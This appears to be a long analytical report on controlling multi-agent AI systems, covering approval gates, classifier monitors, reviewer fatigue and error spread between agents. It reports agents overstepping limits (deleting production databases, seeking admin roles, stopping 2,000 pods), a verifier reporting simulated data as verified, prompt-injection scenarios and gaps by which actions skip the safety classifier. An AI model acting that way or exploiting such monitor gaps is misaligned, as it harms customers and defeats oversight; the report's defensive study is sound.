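Engineers graded automation this way long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these five levels, traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. But the same term can mean different things on different scales. In one scale collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the "consultant" is an AI that acts only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the user, and the agent is in charge.

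Their scale fits separated agents badly because they define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another agent. In the hosting example, the support agent submits the form, so it is the operations agent's user. At level 4 it would also be the approver, and no company should let the agent that talks to strangers approve requests. The company relies on the approval of the engineer on duty, who has no role on the scale because they didn't make the request.

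An autonomy level also doesn't specify which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues list this as an open question for level 4, along with how to stop approvers from rubber-stamping requests. They point out that if an agent needs only a simple approval to do something risky, it may be about as dangerous as one that needs none.

They suggest finding an agent's level by testing it without help, then gradually adding help until its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. This measures how much help the agent needs to do the work, not how much supervision it should have. If the threshold were 90%, an agent that restored the right database 95% of the time without help would get the highest level, even though one customer in 20 would get the wrong database.

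### Sorting actions by risk

Singapore's digital minister launched the first version of the Infocomm Media Development Authority's (IMDA) framework in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The May version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), condenses the five levels to four, from a person approving every action to a person only observing. It also separates autonomy from the "action-space", its term for the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow.

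A company that splits its agents can leave the restart tool out of the support agent, so that no reviewer can let it restart a server by mistake. If the support agent has the tool but must ask before using it, its safety depends on the reviewer's decision.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and gives an example from Dayos, a Singapore company that replaced its own ServiceNow help desk with an AI agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

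- About 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, go through without an engineer. The agent proposes an answer and the employee who filed the ticket confirms it. A reviewer regularly audits a sample.
- For about 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve.
- The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which includes production deployments, security changes and changes to permissions.

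Reversibility is a better test for honest errors than for misuse. An administrator can undo a password reset, but a thief may already have read what was in the account. These tickets come from Dayos's own employees, so the risk is smaller than it was at Meta, but an impostor could still confirm his own request, as Costello did at ServiceNow. The tiers may also be hard to tell apart, since granting an access request usually means changing somebody's permissions. The case study reports annual savings of $121,000 in licence fees but no error rates.

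### Which guidance recommends separate agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD, 2026) gives the clearest official support for separation. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote it with five other cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies tell developers to use separate agents for different functions and to put strict boundaries on the hand-offs between them. They suggest roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", the last of which makes changes. They don't single out customer-facing agents, but using one agent to read support tickets and another to alter servers would fit this advice.

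One of their hypothetical scenarios shows why the boundaries matter. A company uses an agent to sort customers' support tickets and look up their accounts. An attacker takes over an outside scheduling component connected to the agent. The system checks permissions only at start-up, so the attacker can use account functions that should require a fresh check. From there the attacker reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because the company has separate agents but few controls between them.

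IMDA's support for separation is more qualified. In a case study on OpenClaw, it advises companies to avoid a single "all-powerful" agent and use several with narrow rules. Elsewhere it treats multiple agents as a design option that lets a company give each agent its own tools and permissions. But it warns that agents sharing memory may pass sensitive data to a less secure agent. It also warns that agents may work against each other, as when a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints and another blocks them to protect revenue.

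In a notice of 24 July, ASD (2026) recommends minimal permissions and human approval for sensitive or high-impact actions. In another notice, issued after an incident in August, ASD (2026) recommends that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

For wider security practice, the joint guidance refers readers to the Zero Trust Architecture from NIST, the US standards agency, and to threat lists from OWASP, a software security organisation. It warns that OWASP's 2025 list for language models may miss some attacks specific to agents, but its further reading includes OWASP's newer list for agentic applications.

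The six agencies also say that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide when it needs approval, a question Feng and colleagues left open. IMDA adds that the surrounding system should enforce the approval where possible, because a model may forget or bypass a rule in its prompt, such as PocketOS's ban on destructive commands.

The joint guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with its advice on how to approve high-stakes ones. Read strictly, the restriction would rule out an agent that restores customers' databases, however many approvals it needed.

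### A program, a second model or a person

A policy gate works well when the company's records are enough to decide whether to allow an action. For a refund, a program can check that the order exists, belongs to this customer and hasn't already been refunded, and that the money will go back to the original card. But the gate misses anything its rules don't cover.

A second model can judge requests that no rule anticipated. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such model. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the current project without approval. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model used only to decide whether to block them. A quick first pass errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower pass reasons about it and makes the final decision.

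The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages, which might contain planted instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

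The classifier checks a task before one agent passes it to another. To the second agent, the first agent's instruction looks like a message from the user, so everything in it appears authorised. The hosting company's engineer has the same problem when a valid form names the wrong database.

The company could have a second model compare each form with the chat and hold any that don't match. Because this model would read the customer's words, it should be able to stop a form or send it to the engineer, but never approve one. A hostile customer could then at most keep it from flagging a bad form, which would still have to pass the other checks.

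The joint guidance gives second models more authority than that, recommending approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. But it warns that a compromised agent can exploit the trust between agents and the way they reach consensus. Models that read the same misleading text may also all make the same mistake, so a policy gate seems safer wherever fixed rules can determine whether an action is allowed.

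The table shows one way to divide five actions at the hosting company. Each agent's entries show its autonomy level, meaning what it may do without approval.

| Action | Support agent | Operations agent | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Acts alone | Can't contact customers | Nobody |
| Read a record | Acts alone, but only on this customer's records | Acts alone, but only on the account named in the form | Nobody |
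| Issue a refund | Can only request it | Issues it after approval | A policy gate up to $50 per customer per month, an employee above that |
| Restart a service | Can only request it | Restarts it after approval | A policy gate for the customer's own server, an engineer for a shared one |
| Delete data | Can only request it | Deletes it after approval | A policy gate and an engineer |

The refund limit is monthly because a customer could otherwise ask for ten refunds of $40. It also limits the loss if the support agent misreads a complaint and requests refunds that nobody wanted. Restarting a customer's own server affects only her, so a program can approve it after checking that she owns the server. A shared server may be running hundreds of other shops, so restarting it needs approval from the engineer, who may know that one of them is in the middle of a sale.

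Deletion needs both gates for the same reasons a restore does. Some organisations would be stricter. Microsoft's production rule bars Azure SRE Agent from deleting anything, and ASD and its partners want human approval before "system resets", which might include every restart in the table.

### How often users say yes

These approval requirements assume that the reviewer pays attention. Anthropic's account of auto mode reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, the same figure Parkinson and colleagues quoted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

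A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, and if 97% were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Anthropic's figures on settings are more informative, because many people turn the prompts off when they become a nuisance. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

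Users are more critical of plans, the outlines that Claude presents before starting a job, and reject 39% of them. Surely some users reject safe plans because they want the work done differently. Still, a plan makes it easier to see what the agent is trying to do, and a person can consider one plan more carefully than 80 commands. But, as Microsoft warned, an agent may depart from a plan after somebody has approved it.

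### A test with 1,053 reviewers

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers to use Claude Code in a test environment, in what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

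The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, from which the remaining numbers follow:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both the person and the classifier, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. On these figures, adding an inattentive person to a decent classifier gains very little. If the classifier handled routine commands, the person would see fewer prompts and might read them more carefully, but the study didn't test that arrangement.

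The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in the session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many, would produce such a decline. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Sending people fewer requests should help, though it wouldn't have made these testers reliable.

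A real engineer may well do better. The testers had no stake in the code and no customers to lose. They saw the text of a command, whereas the hosting company's engineer sees how many orders a restore would erase. She also has to approve only a few requests, each for something serious. She could still miss a bad one, and Anthropic's test did not measure how well a reviewer in her position performs.

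Anthropic is also comparing people with its own product. The experiment's published results don't include false alarms, and a gate that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The classifier's low false alarm rate comes from a separate, earlier test.

Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that allowed it to use their data. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

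### The classifier's mistakes

The earlier test used three sets of actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The third set was the most relevant to infrastructure agents because it contained 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them.

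The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents only about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The quick first pass missed only 6.6%, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in exchange for far fewer interruptions. That choice makes sense for a programmer's laptop but less sense for a server that holds customers' orders.

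In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. A person could easily make the same mistake with an ambiguous ticket. The hosting company avoids some of these mistakes with a form that names the exact action and database.

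The classifier has also caught the kind of mistake that separating agents is supposed to contain. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units a cluster uses to run software. The classifier blocked both actions, and no report of either case mentions an attacker.

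Outside tests give mixed results. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples and helped Anthropic improve it. The classifier's miss rate on those examples then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time in Auto-review, a mode of OpenAI's Codex in which a model reviews actions. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with no approval step, so the classifier had very few successful attacks to prevent.

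Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from a stress test of 128 ambiguous requests of the kind that infrastructure teams handle. Auto mode let through 81% of the risky actions. This is a second-hand account of deliberately unclear scenarios, so it is weak evidence about everyday use. But one of the causes it gives is credible because it follows from Anthropic's own description. Edits to files inside the project skip the classifier, and many teams keep their server configuration in such files, so an agent could change a production setting without the classifier checking it.

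Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves, and in an earlier post it said auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who checks every action carefully. This seems to conflict with a study in which people approved 86% of dangerous commands. Both could be right if careful reviewers are much better than typical ones, but the study can't show whether they are, because nobody in it was trying to review carefully.

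A company could find out which kind of reviewers it has by copying Anthropic's method. It would occasionally show its engineers dangerous requests that the system will never carry out, and count how many they refuse. IMDA's framework suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. Those measures take less work, but they have the same weakness as the 97% figure, because a reviewer who approves everything quickly might be receiving good requests.

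### Must a person always be involved?

Two US officials differed on how closely people should be involved in AI's work at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, according to MeriTalk (2026). Ajay Phogat, senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said that a person must always be in the loop when AI pursues a goal. Rudolf Rojas, who leads security for an IT programme at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after staff cutbacks and with limited contract support. He would restrict the tools' privileges, monitor them continuously, and let them do the work and report back.

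Phogat's position is easiest to defend for irreversible actions. The PocketOS agent was pursuing a legitimate goal when it deleted the database. In the Kiro case, according to the Financial Times, AWS skipped the second approval that such a change normally required. Phogat's agency also handles sensitive law enforcement information, which it can't take back once it has left the network. ASD's August notice leans toward the same position.

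Rojas argued on staffing grounds that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale, and IMDA agrees. Anthropic's experiment suggests that his argument is stronger than he claimed, because even an agency with enough people to answer every prompt might get little protection from their answers.

The evidence favours Rojas if being in the loop means approving every command. But Phogat's rule adds little work if it only requires a person's consent before an agent deletes records or grants access, because such requests are rare. Rojas also said he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges, which would reduce the number of dangerous actions that people had to review.

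His alternative, monitoring, is also limited when an agent does damage quickly. It can catch an agent that is slowly filling in the wrong records, and an engineer can then correct them. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal, who spoke at the same event and advised dividing tasks among agents with narrow privileges, wants the people responsible for an agent to have a "kill switch", but somebody has to notice the problem before using it. The agent deleted PocketOS's volume in nine seconds, so an engineer watching the log could only have stopped it from deleting something else.

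## Experiments on how errors spread between agents

Splitting a job between two agents gives the second a chance to catch the first one's mistakes. But the hand-off can also lose a correct detail or make a wrong one seem authoritative. Researchers have compared teams of agents with single agents and examined failed runs to find where the errors began. These studies used teams solving benchmark tasks, not a support agent paired with an operations agent, so their results only partly apply to the hosting company.

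### One agent against four kinds of team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement of agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line jobs. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total token budget.

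| Arrangement | How the agents work | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and the system joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate and agree on an answer | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the work and cross-checks the results | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
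| Hybrid | An orchestrator, with some direct exchange between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last two columns count errors differently. In the fourth, every uncompleted task counts as an error, so the figures follow from the completion rates. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, a little higher than the averages imply. The fifth estimates, from the tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause.

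The completion rates are a better guide to how well teams perform than the factor of 17.2. The factor can't mean that unchecked teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agent already failed on 53% of tasks. It also didn't significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues allowed for their other measures. The completion rates suggest that central checking avoids most of the harm of having several agents work unchecked, but on average a centrally checked team does no better than one agent.

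The averages combine very different results across tasks. Centralised teams scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where several agents could research different parts of a question at once. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, centralised teams scored 50% lower than a single agent and independent teams scored 70% lower. One team assigned an agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. On WorkBench, the simulated office tasks, results ranged from 11% worse to 6% better. Some of the losses come from the equal token budgets, since tokens spent on messages weren't available for reasoning. A company that separates its agents for security could pay for more tokens.

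Kim and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. Single agents left out facts they had already established at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. But dividing the work introduced coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which a single agent can't have. These occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

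### What goes wrong at the hand-off

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined failures in 1,642 traces (logs of what the agents did) from seven systems for running teams of agents. The tasks included coding and maths, and the models included GPT-4 and Claude 3. Human experts developed a list of 14 types of failure, which a language model then used to label all the traces.

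About 44% of the failures came from the design of the system, 32% from misalignment between agents and 24% from poor verification. In one case of misalignment, an agent had information about the kind of username a service required but didn't pass it to the agent trying to log in. Some verifiers checked only that a program compiled, not that it did what the user had asked. These percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often a hand-off goes wrong or whether a single agent would have done better.

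In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced each of 95 failed runs to the earliest fault that led to its failure. In ten of them, a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, and the team answered the wrong question. In 68 runs, or 72%, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. One verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

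These figures probably make agents look worse than they are, because the sample contains only failed runs, and runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and fixed the error would often have succeeded. The labels also came from a model, Anthropic's Claude. In 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of it 59% of the time. Wang and colleagues have no labels from people following the same instructions as Claude, so Claude's other labels are harder to judge.

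A hand-off can also pass on a fact without making clear that the next agent must act on it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with cases where the first agent had correctly found a reason to stop. They kept the permissions the same and changed only the hand-off. When it passed on the first agent's judgment directly, every stop remained in effect. When it summarized the judgment or merged it into a plan, the next agent often received a caveat that it could mention and then ignore.

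At the hosting company, the support agent might learn that the shop owner wants to check with her accountant before a restore. If it passed this on in a note as "customer may wish to confirm", the operations agent would have to decide whether to go ahead. The support agent could instead fill in a field as "customer confirmation: pending", and a policy gate that rejects pending forms would then block the restore.

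### One wrong customer number

The hosting company normally takes the account number from the customer's signed-in session. Suppose it also accepts requests by email, where there is no session. The owner of account 40718 asks for last night's backup, and the support agent records 40178, which belongs to another shop. The agent then looks up that account's only database and newest backup and enters both on the form.

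The policy gate correctly finds that account 40178 owns the database, that the backup is a copy of it and that the contract covers restores. The engineer on duty sees that the restore will lose a morning's orders, which is normal, and approves it. The operations agent treats the account number as verified because the form has passed both gates, although nobody has compared the number with the email. The restore then erases the second shop's orders from that morning.

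| Check | Does it catch the wrong number? |
|---|---|
| All five fields are filled in and the account number has five digits | No, it only confirms that the form is complete |
| The account exists and owns the database | No, because the other fields came from the wrong account |
| A digital signature shows that nobody has altered the form | No, because the number was wrong before the support agent signed |
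| The number is the same on the form, the ticket and the restore command | No, because all three copied the same mistake |
| The last digit of each account number is calculated from the others | Usually, if two digits are swapped, but not if the agent picked another customer's real number |
| A program compares the sender's address with the account's registered address | Yes, unless both accounts use the same address |
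| A second model compares the form with the email | Probably, if the email gives the number or the shop's name |
| The account's registered owner must confirm the restore | Yes, if the owner reads the request |

The first four checks compare the form with itself or with records looked up using the wrong number, while the last three compare it with something the mistake didn't affect. An honest customer writing from a new address would fail the address check, so a mismatch should send the form to a person. Since an impostor can forge a sender's address, this check is much better at catching slips than at preventing theft.

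A single agent could have made the same mistake, but it would still have had the email when it opened the database and might have noticed that the shop's name was different. The operations agent can't catch the mismatch because it never receives the email. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists this kind of limited view among the structural risks of using several agents. In the chain studied in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), each agent receives the original request and all earlier outputs. That would let the operations agent compare the two numbers, but it would also expose it to any hostile instruction in the email. It is safer to compare the numbers before the form reaches the operations agent.

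### Tests of checks between agents

In *Maat*, Elina (2026) tested a program that compares each hand-off with a list of what the job allows, such as approved customers and maximum discounts. Her company sells the system. She simulated six business processes, with 6 to 15 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, and planted errors in their data. In an insurance claim, the program detected a change in the policyholder's number between one agent and the next by comparing it with the correct number in an earlier hand-off. Account 40178 was wrong from the start, so the same rule would have no correct number to compare it with.

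The program stopped 94 runs, 45 because it caught a planted error, 13 because it caught some other real defect, and one because of a legitimate request for help. The other 35 stops were false alarms, some of them caused by a rule that treated "no allergies" as a missing answer. Elina first reported that the checks improved results in all six processes, but withdrew the claim when an audit found that the scoring had counted false alarms as caught errors. If false alarms count as failed work, the checked teams did worse than the unchecked ones in four of the six processes.

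*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) used the small model Qwen3-8B to compare free-text hand-offs, structured hand-offs and signed lists of requirements. Under attack, the rate of unsafe actions was 60.4 percentage points lower with signed lists than with structured hand-offs. A program that checked the agents' decisions against the requirements caught 19.7 percentage points more of the violations than a language model did, with far fewer false alarms. But according to the paper, the remaining risk arises before the signature, when the first agent works out the requirements, which is the stage at which 40718 became 40178.

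Another approach is to trace a claim back through the messages that carried it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added a tracing layer to teams of agents. It kept errors, including ones the researchers had planted, from taking over the final result in at least 89% of runs. A system like this could find the mismatch by tracing the account number back to the customer's email.

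### Ten steps with a 2% error rate

Suppose a job has ten steps and each has a 2% chance of introducing an error. If the steps are independent, meaning that an error at one doesn't change the chance of an error at another, the share of runs with at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. Now add a check after each step that catches 80% of errors, and assume that someone corrects each error it catches. The chance that a step lets an error through falls to 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, and the share of runs that let at least one through is

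1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.996¹⁰ ≈ 0.04

or 4%. The 2% and the 80% are invented for illustration. The check also has a cost that this sum leaves out. If it wrongly stopped 2% of correct steps, it would interrupt 18% of the runs that had no errors at all.

Independence matters most when a company adds more checks. A second check at each step that also catches 80% of errors would reduce the 4% to about 0.8% if its misses are independent of the first check's. If all the checks miss the same errors, the figure stays at 4% however many the company adds.

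Agents that run on the same model are likely to miss the same errors, because an email that misleads one will often mislead the others. A false record has the same effect even when the models differ. Once the false entry 40178 is on the form, every agent that uses the form to look up the customer will agree with it. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in six failed runs, in which a corrupted hand-off changed the task and the verifier approved an answer to the wrong question.

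Contact between agents can also create errors. Pitre, Hou and colleagues studied 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds (*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 2026). Many of the failures emerged only after the agents had seen each other's answers, and agents sometimes suppressed a correct minority view.

The 80% is also unlikely to stay constant along a chain. According to *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), errors become harder to detect as successive agents rework them, and the timing of a check matters more than the tool used. A reviewer can more easily catch 40178 by comparing it with an email than by reading a later report that correctly describes the wrong shop. Errors that are caught may still not be corrected. In 29 of Wang and colleagues' failed runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed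 the error.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer a more realistic calculation. They measured how each agent responds to a faulty input, which it may correct, weaken or amplify, and combined these measurements into a prediction for the whole team. In tests with three Qwen models and six team designs, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical prediction. A company would need to measure its own agents this way, since a rate from somebody else's benchmark may not apply.

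### From benchmarks to a support desk

These experiments differ most from the hosting company's setup in permissions. To isolate the effect of teamwork, Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools, whereas the hosting company's two agents have different ones. A support agent that misreads an email can at worst submit a wrong form for one database. It can't delete a volume while trying to fix something else, as PocketOS's agent did. A benchmark that counts completed tasks doesn't measure how well permissions limit the damage from an error.

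Task scores also count all failures the same. If the hosting company fails to restore a database, the customer has to wait, but if it restores the wrong one, somebody else loses orders. A check that refused wrong restores wouldn't raise a benchmark score, but it would prevent most of the harm. Of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, 72 ended with a wrong result and 23 with none. The study can't show how much harm wrong changes do, because in 92 of the runs no agent touched a shared or outside system.

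The agents are also arranged differently. The hosting company's agents form a short chain: one fills in a form and the other acts on it. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the independent agents never passed work to each other, and the orchestrator could check a result against the task it had assigned, whereas the operations agent has only the form. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems Cemri and colleagues studied also shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of those systems' failures, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own records, while other failures arise only when agents have private information or answer to different people. The 32% share for misalignment is therefore a poor forecast for two separated agents.

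Newer models probably make fewer mistakes at each step than the ones in these tests. That may weaken the argument for using teams of agents to improve accuracy, because Kim and colleagues found that adding agents helped less, and often hurt, once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. Fewer mistakes don't affect the security argument, which is about what a hijacked agent can access.

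The mechanism behind the wrong customer number should carry over better than any of the rates, because it doesn't depend on how often models make mistakes. To measure its own rates, the hosting company could put wrong account numbers into requests on a test copy of its system and count how many lead to a change. Running the same requests through a single agent with both sets of tools would show whether separating the agents catches more mistakes than it adds.
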